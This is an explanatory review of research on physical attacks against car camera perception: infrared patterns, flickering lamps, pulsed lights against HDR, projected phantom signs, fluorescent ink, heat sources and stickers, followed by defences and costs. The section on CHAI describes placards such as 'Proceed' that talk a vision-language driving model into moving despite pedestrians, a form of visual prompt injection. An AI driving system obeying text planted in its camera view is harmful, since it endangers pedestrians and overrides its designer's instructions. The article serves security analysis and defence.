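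Both methods also need a real sign to alter. Neither team projected a sign onto a blank surface or wrote a legible number in infrared. A grid of 16 by 16 squares could hold a crude digit, and Zimmer and colleagues mention costly infrared projectors that can draw much finer patterns, but they did not test one. Zimmer and colleagues tested openly available models rather than any manufacturer's software, and Kühr and colleagues did not test a commercial vehicle. So no one has yet shown that a production car would read an infrared sign with a message chosen by an attacker.

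## What else can a camera register that a driver does not notice?

Cameras can record flicker too fast for the eye and images too brief for most drivers to notice. Thermal cameras can detect heat, which nobody can see. In other cases, the driver can see the object but doesn't know that the car's software treats it as a road sign or an instruction. None of these effects depends on near-infrared light, so an infrared-cut filter would not prevent them.

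### Flicker that becomes stripes

People see a lamp as steady once it flickers faster than about 50 to 90 times a second, but a camera with a rolling shutter records each row of the image at a slightly different moment. If a lamp lighting a sign flashes red and then blue while the camera reads the rows that contain the sign, the picture shows a red stripe and a blue one, where a person sees an evenly lit, slightly purple sign.

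Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used such stripes to make a classifier misread signs. In their model, the brightness of a point in row v is

I(v) = A + L · g(v)

where A is its brightness in ambient light, L is what the lamp would add at full strength, and g(v) is the lamp's average output, from 0 to 1, while that row collects light.

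Their camera, a model that Baidu's Apollo platform uses, has 1,088 rows and starts exposing each one 30 microseconds after the row above. From 20 metres away, a stop sign 75 cm tall covers about 150 rows, which the camera reads in 4.5 milliseconds. With a 1-millisecond exposure, the edge of a stripe blurs across about 33 rows, so several stripes can fit on the sign. A 4-millisecond exposure spreads the blur across about 133 rows, nearly the whole sign. In the team's laboratory tests, the targeted attack failed at every distance with the longer exposure. By contrast, the spinning infrared display that Kühr and colleagues built needs an exposure long enough for a full turn.

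Stripes drift up or down the picture if the lamp's flicker doesn't match the camera's frame rate, and the sign moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. Guo and colleagues therefore tracked the car and adjusted the lamp continuously, which was enough for an untargeted attack. To produce a chosen label, they also needed a sensor inside the victim's car to detect when each frame began, so an attacker would need physical access to the car, perhaps through a dishonest garage.

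The main outdoor test used a stop sign and a car moving at about 10 km/h, by day under partly cloudy skies. Random stripes caused almost no errors. The untargeted attack produced a wrong label in 81.5 per cent of frames on average when the team knew the classifier's internal parameters, and in 73.4 per cent with black-box access. But the wrong label kept changing, and the most common one appeared in only about half the frames. The targeted attack made the classifier output "priority road" in about 83 per cent of frames with either kind of access. The paper's headline rates of 94 and 97 per cent come from the best runs.

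The results also depended on the sign. In stationary tests with black-box access, the untargeted attack never worked on a yield sign.

There is less evidence that people cannot notice the attack. Guo and colleagues did not test it on human observers, but they recommend doing so. A driver can see that a lamp is lighting the sign, and quick eye movements can reveal flicker that is normally much too fast to see, as when LED tail lamps leave a trail of dots across a driver's view. The targeted version may be easier to notice because it plays its pattern once per frame, 30 times a second, which is slow enough for people to see. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that flicker at the frame rate would be noticeable, but they describe how to fill the gaps only for the untargeted version.

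### Pulses that disturb the merging of exposures

In a scene with both deep shadow and bright light, many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them. The short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and the long ones in dark areas. This technique, high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, works only if the lighting stays the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disrupted HDR imaging by pointing a rapidly pulsing lamp at the camera.

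One common way to merge exposures is to estimate the scene's brightness, E, from a weighted average:

E = Σ w_j · (I_j / t_j) / Σ w_j

Here I_j is the pixel value in exposure j, t_j is the exposure time and w_j is the weight. Adding light can produce a darker picture. Suppose three equally weighted exposures each indicate a brightness of 10, until a pulse during the longest one raises its estimate to 100. The average becomes 40, and the camera may darken the whole picture to compensate for the brief light. A stronger pulse could push the long exposure to its maximum value. The software might then discard that exposure and use only the short ones, which are too dark to show the shadows.

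In the team's tests, half of an iPhone 16 Pro's frames were at least 80 per cent darker under a pulsing lamp than under a steady one. In a separate comparison with the lamp off, however, the pulses made the phone's typical frame brighter. A Wyze security camera's median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 with a steady lamp and 9.0 with a pulsing one, so the pulses mostly cancelled the lamp's extra light in a scene that was already nearly dark.

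HDR merging also cannot explain all the darkening. One camera did not merge exposures, yet 27 to 30 per cent of its frames, depending on the comparison, lost at least half their brightness.

For a test closer to driving, Domeke and colleagues used a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs OpenPilot software. The car was parked with the lamp 3 metres in front of it. The part of the image containing a traffic cone was at least 50 per cent darker than with the lamp off in 23 per cent of frames, but more than three times as bright in the typical frame. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian never darkened that much, but glare spread around them. With the lamp off and an object ahead, OpenPilot's screen showed a blocked path in red. With the lamp pulsing, it showed neither a blocked path nor a clear one. The team did not observe the software's internal decisions, so the cause is unknown. The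 software may have missed the object, for example, or stopped planning a path by design.

The attack uses visible light, so a driver could easily notice a bright lamp aimed at the car from a few metres away. The lamp pulses more than a hundred times a second and may look steady, so the driver may not realise that it is affecting the camera's picture. The attack works mainly in low light. In a daytime simulation, it changed the picture's brightness by less than about 8 per cent even at the closest settings. It is not expected to work on sensors that capture bright and dark detail at the same moment.

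### Images that vanish before the driver looks

A driver can miss a fully visible image if it appears only briefly. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues described "phantom attacks" on driver-assistance systems. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a study of optical illusions used against face recognition, summarises their method as projecting short-lived, flat images of pedestrians or road signs that a car's software treats as real.

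If an image appears for half a second, a camera running at 30 frames a second records it 15 times. That may be enough for software that waits for several matching frames. A driver checking a mirror could miss the image, and one who saw it might take it for part of an advertisement. Unlike infrared light, the image would be visible to a passenger who was looking, and an ordinary dashcam would record it.

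In an earlier experiment, described in *MobilBye* (2019), researchers used a drone to project a speed limit sign in front of a moving Renault Captur equipped with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance system. The device reported a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30 km/h.

The projected number did not have to be a real speed limit. A person who saw a limit of 71 would probably suspect a mistake or a joke, but the device read it as 70. It also read 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110, though it ignored 27, 43 and 150. Each wrong reading began with the same digit as the projected number, which suggests that the software loosely matched the image to a limit it could recognize.

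### Ink that appears under ultraviolet light

Fluorescent ink is nearly transparent in ordinary light but glows under an ultraviolet lamp. A molecule in the ink absorbs an ultraviolet photon, loses some of the energy, and emits the rest as a photon with a longer wavelength. For example, a 360 nm photon carries about 3.4 electronvolts. If the molecule loses 0.7 electronvolts, the emitted photon has 2.7 electronvolts and a wavelength of about 460 nm, which people see as blue.

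The camera therefore records ordinary visible light, and so does the driver's eye. The lamp's beam is invisible, but the glowing mark isn't.

*ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls its fluorescent patterns invisible because the ink is hard to see before and after the attack. An attacker could switch on an ultraviolet lamp for one car and leave the sign looking normal to everyone else. The ink becomes slightly easier to see over several days, and some ultraviolet lamps glow purple.

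The team recorded signs with the cameras of a Tesla Model Y on a closed road, then ran the videos through research models. The pictures are realistic, but the tests do not show how Tesla's own software would respond. The table gives the success rate as a percentage, with the range across two detectors or four classifiers. The false sign was a blank sign with a simple border drawn in the ink, and the detectors identified it as a stop sign.

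| Light at the sign (lux) | False sign detected | Real sign not detected | Real sign misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98.3–98.7 | 87.8–91.6 | 98.9–100 |
| 1,000 | 88.3–95.2 | 64.9–69.2 | 92.2–94.3 |
| 3,000 | 83.4–89.6 | 25.9–31.5 | 74.6–84.1 |

With the ink, hiding a sign is the hardest of the three goals in brighter light. But Zimmer and colleagues found that with infrared shadows, hiding kept working in light where attempts to produce chosen labels failed. This may be because their infrared lamp changed the colour of most of the sign, whereas the ink covers only small patches.

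Speed also affected the success rate for a false sign, which fell from 98 to 83 per cent with one detector and from 91 to 77 per cent with the other as the car went from standing still to 15 km/h.

A later study, *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), relies on disguise instead. Its ink becomes visible under ultraviolet light, and the mark is shaped like a red heart so that it passes for graffiti. A driver may see the heart and ignore it. The method works only if the attacker has already trained the recognition model to respond to the heart and the car uses that model.

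### Heat that only a thermal camera detects

Thermal cameras detect the much longer infrared wavelengths that warm objects emit. The wavelength at which an object emits most strongly depends on its temperature:

λ (in micrometres) ≈ 2,900 / T (in kelvins)

Human skin, at around 305 kelvins, emits most strongly near 9.5 micrometres. A photon at that wavelength carries about 0.13 electronvolts, roughly a ninth of the energy needed to free an electron in silicon, so an ordinary camera's silicon sensor cannot detect it, even without an infrared-cut filter. Thermal cameras commonly use tiny plates whose electrical resistance changes as the radiation warms them.

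The paint and lettering on a road sign are usually at almost the same temperature, so a thermal camera registers little of the message. Attacks on thermal cameras therefore mostly target the detection of people.

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks that involve heat, describes Heat is On, a study of three commercial thermal cameras. The study exploits the processing that turns small temperature differences into a usable picture. One step in this processing, equalisation, adjusts the contrast to suit the range of temperatures in view.

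A hot object could hide a pedestrian from a thermal camera by reducing the contrast in the image. Suppose a scene ranges from 10 to 35 °C and the camera spreads those 25 degrees over 256 shades of grey. A pedestrian at 30 °C then differs from a wall at 15 °C by about 154 shades. If someone adds an object at 110 °C, the camera has to spread the same 256 shades over 100 degrees, and the pedestrian differs from the wall by only about 38. Real cameras use more complex methods, which can also enlarge a small heat source into a blob big enough for the software to detect as an object.

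According to the survey, the attacks in Heat is On reduced the accuracy of pedestrian detection by roughly 50 per cent, and by 45 per cent in systems that combine thermal and ordinary cameras. Combining the two is a common way to guard against the failure of either one. The survey notes that driving software often gives thermal detections more weight at night or in fog, when the ordinary picture has little contrast. The software then has the least visual evidence with which to correct a thermal error.

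Some thermal attacks are visible too. In another study the survey describes, a cheap board of light bulbs reduced a detector's accuracy on pedestrians in thermal video by 34.5 per cent. A driver could presumably see the lit bulbs, but not their effect on the thermal image. If the attack used a warm object that gives off no visible light, the driver would not have a glow as a clue.

### Words that the driver can read but the car obeys

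Some attacks use images that are fully visible to drivers. *bAdvertisement* (2022) proposes printing a road sign inside an advertisement, so that driver-assistance software detects the sign while people notice only the advertisement. A stop sign in a poster, for example, might cause a car to brake suddenly. The driver can see the sign but has no reason to pick it out from the rest of the picture.

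*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses written instructions to attack vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text as output. One of these models, DriveLM, answers a series of questions about the road, such as whether there is a pedestrian, before it decides what the vehicle should do. A conventional sign classifier has no label for a placard that reads "Proceed", but a vision-language model can read the word and act on it.

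The paper describes the model's processing as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

where I is the image, p is the designer's text prompt, and y is the decision. One component, f_v, converts the image into numbers, and another, f_t, does the same for the prompt. The language model, f_l, then processes both together. The designer's instructions arrive through p and a stranger's placard arrives through I, but nothing in this structure guarantees that the model will obey only the designer.

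In one example, pedestrians were crossing in front of the vehicle and someone held up a sign reading "Proceed". DriveLM correctly decided to stop. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the same word, DriveLM decided to proceed.

Burbano and colleagues therefore search for both the wording and the appearance of the sign. They test each candidate on several images of a scene, because an attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will record. The attack needs only black-box access to the model, but they assume that the attacker knows the vehicle's task and the designer's standing instructions to the model.

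The attacks' best reported success rates were 81.8 per cent against DriveLM, 72.8 per cent against a simulated drone choosing where to land, and 95.5 per cent against a system that tracks objects from the air. The reported rate with a real robotic vehicle was more than 87 per cent. These systems make decisions through text, so the rates do not apply to cars whose software only assigns labels to signs.

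A driver may understand the word on the placard and still not expect the car to obey it. In the example with the colours, a person would read both versions as the same message and could not tell which one would work. The attack also succeeded in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so the driver might not be able to read the sign.

A car has to obey a genuine "road closed" sign, so a designer cannot make the model ignore all writing. People usually judge a sign's authority from its shape, its position and who put it there. A model that follows written signs needs to make the same judgement, but a forger can copy an official sign's shape and position.

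## Would production cars on real roads be fooled?

Infrared light can make a production car misread a sign only if the camera that reads its signs lacks an effective infrared-cut filter. Tesla is the only named carmaker for which a published test suggests that the camera lacks one, and that test used an older model. Even with an unfiltered camera, a wrong reading may not matter, because commercial software can remember earlier readings and may check readings against a map. The best evidence on how such software handles misleading signs comes from tests of printed stickers rather than infrared light, and most of the stickers failed to fool it.

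### Which production cameras detect infrared?

Four teams' claims about filters in production cars rest largely on a single 2021 test, in which Wang and colleagues got one Tesla Model 3 to display a fake red light. Sato and colleagues cite it when they state that Model 3 cameras lack filters. Zimmer and colleagues cite it, along with a review of sensor types, when they write that filters are often missing from most modern vehicles. Kühr and colleagues cite both the test and the paper by Sato and colleagues. The only other direct evidence is an unnamed production car that Sato and colleagues mention in their slides.

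The lamps in the Model 3 test shone straight at the cameras. A reflection is much dimmer, so the test does not show that the cameras would record a pattern on a sign. Suppose a weak filter lets through 1 per cent of infrared light. A lamp 200 times brighter than needed to saturate a pixel would still saturate it, but a reflected patch that would have added 60 brightness steps without the filter would add less than one.

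The test also doesn't show how newer Teslas would respond. Tesla has used a newer sensor, Sony's IMX963, since early 2023, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Might Be Swapping Cameras* (2025). A table in Electrek's *Tesla hints at new camera upgrade* lists a "Deep Red IR Cut" lens coating for the newer cameras and a standard coating for the older ones. If that is right, newer Teslas block at least some infrared light. But the table gives no source for the coating, and it lists the newer sensor as an estimated IMX490, while the article's text names the IMX963.

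The same table lists ordinary red, green and blue filters for the newer cameras, and red and clear filters for the older ones. Infrared light that got through would then produce a different false colour, so results from the 2021 car might not apply to the newer cameras. The hardware may be changing again, as both articles report that recent Tesla software refers to another sensor, the IMX00N, whose specifications are not public.

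In the forum thread *side cameras appear purplish in color 2022 model y*, one person reports that the image turns more purple in brighter sun, and another compares it to a photograph taken without an infrared filter. This is consistent with how infrared affects colour, but the thread concerns side cameras, and one participant asks whether a software update caused the change. Another forum member, android04, believes that the cameras do not detect infrared and that their colours look odd because Tesla designed them for a computer. The clear filters in the older cameras could also distort colour. Owners can save video from these cameras, so someone could find out whether a particular car's cameras detect infrared by lighting a sign with an infrared lamp and checking the recording.

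The evidence for Mobileye and Mercedes is much weaker. Sato and colleagues support their general claim about unfiltered production cameras partly with Mobileye's "About" page and Tesla's Autopilot page, which are poor sources for a technical detail. Zimmer and colleagues say that Mobileye and Mercedes choose infrared-sensitive cameras, but give no source for either company. They also cite patents on infrared-sensitive cameras, but a patented idea may never be built. The claims may be true of dedicated night-vision cameras, which some driver-assistance systems already use, but a car may read signs with a different camera.

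Teardown reports, which describe what engineers find when they take a car's electronics apart, could provide better evidence. Sato and colleagues mention reports on an Audi A8 and a BMW 320i as places where an attacker might look up a camera's specifications, not as proof that either car lacks a filter.

Zimmer and colleagues also point to recent hardware, such as the STURDeCAM88, a camera module from e-con Systems that has no infrared filter. Developers can buy it, but this doesn't show that any carmaker has installed it. They also cite a 2024 laboratory design for a sensor that would show accurate colours by day and still detect infrared at night. Conventional day-and-night cameras do this by moving a filter out of the way in the dark. Either design would protect a car mainly in daylight, when infrared patterns are already too faint to work, and leave it exposed at night.

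### Stickers against four commercial cars

No published study has tested infrared patterns on the sign recognition of a commercial car. The closest substitute comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, who put printed stickers on signs and drove production cars past them. (Ningfei Wang, who led this study, is not the Wei Wang of the 2021 Tesla test.)

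The team tested four of these five car models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four, and call them C1 to C4. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from software and used two public recognition models to prepare the stickers, which gave six designs for each type of sign. They used no knowledge of the cars' software to make the designs.

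The team ran the tests on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. They drove past each sign three times at about 8 km/h, starting roughly 50 metres away, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when its driver needed it. Every car displayed every clean sign. The table shows how many of the six designs hid each sign, and whether the car remembered a sign that the team had briefly shown and then removed.

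| Car | Stop sign hidden | 25 mph sign hidden | Remembered a removed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | not supported | no |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C3 | not supported | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4 | not supported | 0 of 6 | yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67 per cent) worked. In the original papers, the same three methods succeeded in 51.6 per cent of cases on average when researchers moved them from one model to another. One method also fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but hid nothing from these four cars.

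The two designs that worked hid the stop sign from C2 on all three passes. One of them came from a method with a transfer rate of only 18.9 per cent in its original paper. Tests on research models can therefore underestimate the danger to a particular car as well as overestimate it. But with only three passes, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37 per cent, and three failures with a rate of up to 63 per cent.

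The claim that the results cover at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is also generous. The figure includes sales from all five possible brands, although the team tested only four, and it assumes that every model from a brand behaves like the one tested.

Daylight also matters for infrared attacks. The team measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux, more than twenty times the light in which infrared patterns have worked on real signs. The stickers were clearly visible and still failed against most of the cars, and a projected infrared pattern would hardly have shown up in that light.

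### How a remembered sign changes the outcome

Researchers usually report the share of video frames in which an attack works. But a commercial car may store a sign's type and position once it detects the sign, and keep both until it has passed the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove the car past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a record of an object for no more than three seconds after losing sight of it.

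This memory makes a sign harder to hide. If the car detects a stop sign once from 25 metres away, hiding the sign for the rest of the approach makes no difference. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, because a single detection can be enough.

The team put this into a formula. Suppose a car can detect a sign from d metres away, drives at v metres per second and needs t seconds to store a reading. It then has

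m = d / (v · t)

chances to store the sign before passing it. If an attack works with probability f at each chance, then

chance of hiding a real sign = f^m

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − f)^m

When f varies with distance, the full version multiplies the separate probabilities for each stretch of road.

Suppose a car detects a sign from 30 metres, drives at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and needs half a second to store the sign. It then has four chances to store the sign before passing it. An attack that works half the time at each chance will hide a real sign on only 6 per cent of approaches, but will plant a false one on 94 per cent. Even an attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each chance will hide the sign on only 66 per cent of approaches.

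Wang, Xie and colleagues then recalculated the success rates of three published methods, using their own outdoor measurements and the research models that each method was designed to fool. On average, the methods hid the sign in 57, 87 and 48 per cent of frames. When the calculation included the car's memory of signs it had already detected, the rates fell to 7, 45 and 5 per cent. The last method hid the sign in 89 per cent of frames within 5 metres, but in only 3 per cent between 15 and 20 metres, where a car would have had time to detect and store it. The team also tried one method on models it was not designed to fool. The calculated success rate was 12 per cent for hiding a stop sign and 64 per cent for creating a false one.

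The formula treats each chance as independent, which probably makes hiding a sign look harder than it is. An attack might work throughout half of all approaches and fail throughout the other half, perhaps because of the light. Its success rate at each chance would be 50 per cent, and it would hide the sign on 50 per cent of approaches, whereas the formula would give 6 per cent.

Memory doesn't fully explain the results on the roof either. None of the six stickers hid the stop sign from C1, which had no such memory, but two fooled C2, which had it. The stickers probably failed mostly because the cars' recognition models differ from the public ones, and partly because of memory.

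For infrared, the formula's prediction depends heavily on how long a car needs to store a sign, which nobody outside the companies knows. In their drives at 30 km/h, Zimmer and colleagues hid a sign in 85.7 per cent of frames. For a car that could detect the sign from 30 metres, the formula predicts that the sign would stay hidden on 57 per cent of approaches if the car needed a full second to store it, but on 0.4 per cent if it needed only a tenth of a second.

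Most infrared attacks make a car misread a sign rather than miss it, and their effect depends on whether the car replaces its first reading with later ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues discuss this case but did not test it. Suppose an infrared display makes a car misread a speed limit at 15 metres but not at 5, as happened with some of the research models that Kühr and colleagues tested. A car that keeps its first reading would store the wrong limit, while one that updates its reading would correct the mistake before passing the sign. With a stop sign, a car that updates might alternate between displaying the right and wrong signs.

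If a car keeps its first reading, the false label could remain after the infrared light goes off. One second was enough for three of the commercial cars to store a genuine sign, so an attacker might switch on a pattern briefly, and the sign would look normal by the time the car arrived.

### Does a wrong label change the driving?

The tests on the four cars measured what appeared on the dashboard, not whether the car braked or accelerated. In a car that only displays signs, a wrong speed limit matters only if the driver believes it. The three cars that recognised speed limits displayed the new limit only as they passed the sign, so a driver would see the wrong limit just after the correct one on the sign.

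A wrong label is more dangerous when the car sets its own speed. Sato and colleagues cite a 2020 *Daily Mail* article whose headline says that Teslas in cruise control accelerated up to 85 mph in a 35 mph zone because of a two-inch strip of tape. The paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. Both cases involved visible changes to the sign, so they make it plausible that a production car would act on a wrong label but aren't evidence that infrared light could produce one.

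The effect also depends on other traffic and how early the car can detect it. A car that misses a stop sign might still detect a lorry crossing in front of it and brake. A junction that looks empty but has a poor view of the side road would be more dangerous, because the car might detect an approaching vehicle too late.

### Can maps and other sensors catch the error?

If a car's map contains the sign, the car can check its camera's reading against the map. Zimmer and colleagues reply that map data is often missing or outdated on new roads, at indoor sites and in construction zones. They add that a car would probably brake if its camera read 20 km/h where the map gave 80. They cite no evidence for either point, but the first is reasonable. A road crew can put up a temporary limit in an hour, so a car has to use the camera's reading instead of the map's at least sometimes.

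Whether the car would brake depends on how its designer resolves conflicts between the map and the camera. If the car always uses the lower limit, a map limit of 50 keeps it at 50 even when the camera misreads the sign as 100, and the attack fails. But if the map gives 100 and the camera reads 30, the car slows down, perhaps sharply. Trusting the map more would prevent this false braking, but the car would then ignore some genuine temporary limits.

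It is unclear how many production cars compare what their cameras detect with map data. Wang, Xie and colleagues found 13 popular American-market brands that offer sign recognition. For 12 of them, including all those tested, the websites and manuals mention only the camera as a source. This is weak evidence that the cars don't use maps as a check, since a manual may leave out such details. The tests could not show whether the cars did so, because they used temporary signs on the roof of a car park, which no map would include. On a public road, a map might restore a sign that an attack had hidden, which would lower the success rate further.

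Lidar and radar are less help with signs. They can confirm that a flat object stands beside the road, but they generally cannot read the number painted on it. Wang and colleagues argue that a car has to trust its camera because other sensors cannot measure an object's shape, colour or texture. The claim about shape is too strong, because a detailed lidar scan might show that a sign has eight sides, which would contradict the label "speed limit". The scan would not help with a 30 misread as an 80, because both signs have the same outline.

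These sensors are more useful against a false object. If the camera detects a vehicle where lidar measures only empty road, the mismatch is a reason to doubt the camera. But Zimmer and colleagues assume a car that relies only on cameras, as recent Teslas do.

### Has anyone attacked a car this way on a public road?

None of the four infrared studies appears to cite a confirmed attack on a public road. Their results come from the researchers' own experiments. An attack could still have happened, since research papers do not systematically record incidents.

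An attack might also escape notice. Once the light is off, the sign looks normal, and a driver would probably report a fault in the car. If the car had saved its camera images, investigators could find the false colour in them, but they would have to know to look for it. The lack of confirmed cases is what we would expect if attacks are very rare, but a few might also have occurred without being confirmed yet.

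### Why not just cover the sign?

Someone who wants to stop a car from reading a sign could cover it, turn it round or take it away. This works in full sun, against every camera, and without any knowledge of filters or software. Zimmer and colleagues claim that their infrared equipment costs less than 50 dollars, but a bag to cover the sign costs less. Someone who wants the car to read a different speed limit could put up a false sign. The car's memory helps the attacker here too. Wang, Xie and colleagues examined a refinement meant to make false stop signs work from more distances. It raised the average success rate per frame by about 22 percentage points. With memory included, the success rate rose only from 98.2 to 100 per cent, so the version without the refinement was almost as good.

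The infrared researchers reply that their methods are selective and reversible, and do not change how the sign looks to human drivers. Drivers would soon notice a missing stop sign and might report it, whereas an infrared pattern could stay in place without anyone complaining. The pattern also does no permanent damage to the sign, and Kühr and colleagues can switch their display off between cars. Dazzling the camera is less selective because it disables the whole picture, and it may trigger a warning, as it did in the 2021 Tesla test.

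A pattern that stays on affects every passing car with a suitable camera and similar software, so to single out one car, the attacker needs a person or another camera to recognise it and switch on the light at the right moment. The spinning display has to sit in front of the sign, where a passer-by could see the hardware even though its light is invisible.

The invisibility of an infrared pattern to human drivers can also work against the attacker, because a driver who still sees the correct stop sign has a chance to brake. Covering the sign misleads both the car and its driver, so it is the greater threat for indiscriminate sabotage. Infrared makes more sense for someone who wants to affect a particular car, or one maker's cars, and have the result look like a software fault.

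## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The best defence researchers have tested is an infrared-cut filter. It may make the camera less sensitive at night, though none of the four infrared studies measured this loss. Software that checks the picture for traces of infrared would be easier to add to existing cars. It has done well in some small tests, but if attacks are rare, most of its alarms will be false.

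### How well does a filter work?

Kühr and colleagues filmed their spinning infrared display with the same model of Sony sensor, with and without a filter. Their two main networks misread every unfiltered image but read every filtered one correctly, with an average confidence of about 93 per cent. The result was the same whether the display showed two wedges or a full disc. The filter works with any recognition software because it keeps the pattern out of the image.

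A filter blocks some infrared wavelengths better than others, because it has to let through red light up to about 700 nm and goes from clear to opaque gradually. The display shines at 860 nm, well beyond that limit, but the laser that Sato and colleagues used shines at 780 nm, so a poorly chosen filter might let through more of the laser's light. If a filter passes a fraction τ of the light, an attacker needs a source 1/τ times as strong for the same effect. With τ at 1 per cent, that is a hundred times as strong, which would put even the weaker laser settings in those tests into the most hazardous laser class.

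### What does a filter cost?

In 2021, Wang and colleagues put the price of a filter at $100 to $150, compared with roughly $1,000 for a car camera. They count at least six cameras on an automated vehicle, and six filters would add $600 to $900. Those look like prices for single parts, and a carmaker buying in bulk would presumably pay far less. It could also fit filters only to the cameras that read signs and traffic lights.

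The loss of light at night is a better reason to hesitate about fitting an infrared filter. Wang and colleagues point out that moonlight, halogen lamps and vehicle lights all contain infrared, and a camera that collects it can use a shorter exposure. Suppose infrared makes up 40 per cent of the light that an unfiltered camera collects on a dark road. With a filter, the camera would need a 20-millisecond exposure to collect as much light as it did in 12 milliseconds without one. At 50 km/h, the car moves 28 cm during the longer exposure instead of 17 cm, so nearby objects blur more.

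The 40 per cent is an invented figure, and the true share depends on the lamps. Halogen headlamps emit a lot of infrared and white LEDs emit hardly any, so the filter's disadvantage shrinks as LEDs replace halogen. Signs should also be affected less than pedestrians or animals, because their retroreflective sheeting makes them some of the brightest things in a headlamp beam.

Wang and colleagues also say that a filter could make the camera's colours inaccurate. Filters normally make colours more accurate, but engineers would have to recalibrate software tuned to unfiltered pictures. To make up for weaker night vision, the team suggests adding lidar, which at about $5,000 would cost far more than the filters.

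Cars already on the road are harder to protect, and Kühr and colleagues accept that refitting them may not be feasible. The filter normally sits between the lens and the sensor, inside a sealed housing, and adding a layer of glass there shifts the focus, so a workshop would probably have to replace the whole camera. The carmaker might also need to retrain its recognition networks, which were trained on images that contained infrared.

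Another option is to cover signs with film that absorbs infrared. Zimmer and colleagues tried this on a speed limit sign, but the films they used made the sign much harder to recognise in natural light. A better film may be possible, since the one 3M used for its invisible barcodes is nearly clear to the eye and absorbs infrared at longer wavelengths. But no film on the sign would stop the spinning display, which sits in front of the sign and shines straight at the camera.

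### Could a camera keep infrared and still read signs safely?

In principle, a car could defend against infrared signs and signals if it can separate infrared from visible light. Three designs might do this, but none of the four teams tested them against an infrared attack.

A switchable filter covers the sensor in good light and moves aside in the dark, so its protection depends on the light level at which it moves. Sato and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues ran their main tests on real signs at 100 lux or more, but a lit main road often has only 10 to 30 lux. A camera that kept its filter in place down to 50 lux would have been protected in all those tests, but would not be on most roads at night. The car could also slide the filter in briefly whenever it detects a sign. If that took a fifth of a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 3 metres, which is acceptable when the sign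 is 30 metres away. The drawback is that the moving part has to survive years of vibration.

A sensor with separate infrared pixels needs no moving part. Software can use those pixels to estimate the infrared at each point and subtract it from the colours:

v_c = m_c − a_c · i

Here m_c is the measured value of colour channel c, i is the reading from the infrared pixels, a_c is the share of infrared that leaks into that channel, and v_c is the corrected value. Suppose a white patch on a sign would read 100 in visible light alone, infrared adds 60, and a_c is 1. The channel reads 160, and the software subtracts 60 to recover 100.

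The subtraction fails when a pixel reaches its maximum. If infrared adds 200 to a visible value of 100, the true total is 300, but the pixel stops at 255. The software subtracts 200 and gets 55, a dark patch that isn't on the sign. A safe design would have to treat such pixels as unknown. The grain of laser light can also differ between neighbouring pixels, so the infrared pixel may not measure what fell on the colour pixel beside it. Even when the correction fails, a strong pattern in the infrared channel with no counterpart in visible light would be good evidence of an attack.

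The third design uses two cameras, one with a filter and one without. If both read "stop", the car accepts the label. If the filtered camera reads "stop" and the other reads "speed limit 50", the car should use the filtered camera's label, because ordinary signs are meant to be read in visible light. The car can still use the unfiltered camera to detect pedestrians in the dark. Comparing labels is safer than comparing colours, since sunlight also contains infrared and would make the colours in the two pictures differ all day.

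This design looks the most practical, since many cars already have several forward cameras and a carmaker could filter one of them. But the cameras often have different fields of view, and a distant sign may be legible to only one. The filtered camera would also have to read signs well enough at night, which has not been measured in this literature.

### Why general-purpose defences struggle

Many defences against altered images were not designed with infrared in mind. One of the strongest in theory is PatchCleanser, by Chong Xiang and colleagues, which has a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee applies when the attacker can change only one patch of the image, up to a known size.

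The software covers a small area of the image with a blank mask, classifies the result, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The designer chooses the positions so that at least one mask will completely cover any possible patch. On a clean image, the labels should all agree. If there is a patch, the mask that covers it removes the attack, so its label differs from the rest. To test that label, the software keeps the mask in place and adds a second mask in each position in turn. It accepts the label only if the second mask never changes it.

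The guarantee holds for an image x with the correct label y if

F(x with masks i and j) = y for every pair i, j

where F is the classifier. Whatever the patch looks like, one mask covers it. With that mask in place, the image is the same as a masked clean image, so every second mask still gives y, and the software accepts y. A wrong label cannot pass the second round, because one of the added masks will cover the patch and bring back y.

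Road signs do not meet the condition, because a mask can hide a digit on a speed limit sign or make a 3 look like an 8, whereas a photograph of a dog is still recognisable with a small area missing. In one example from Sato and colleagues, the classifier labelled a stop sign "yield" under all 36 combinations of masks, because every combination hid the same important features. A car has no independent way to check the label, so it would treat this agreement as confirmation. Sato and colleagues count such cases as wrongly certified.

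The table gives their averages over two types of sign and several classifiers, as percentages. They simulated the laser attacks and limited the disc to about 10 pixels across. The small mask was 9 pixels wide and the large one 12.

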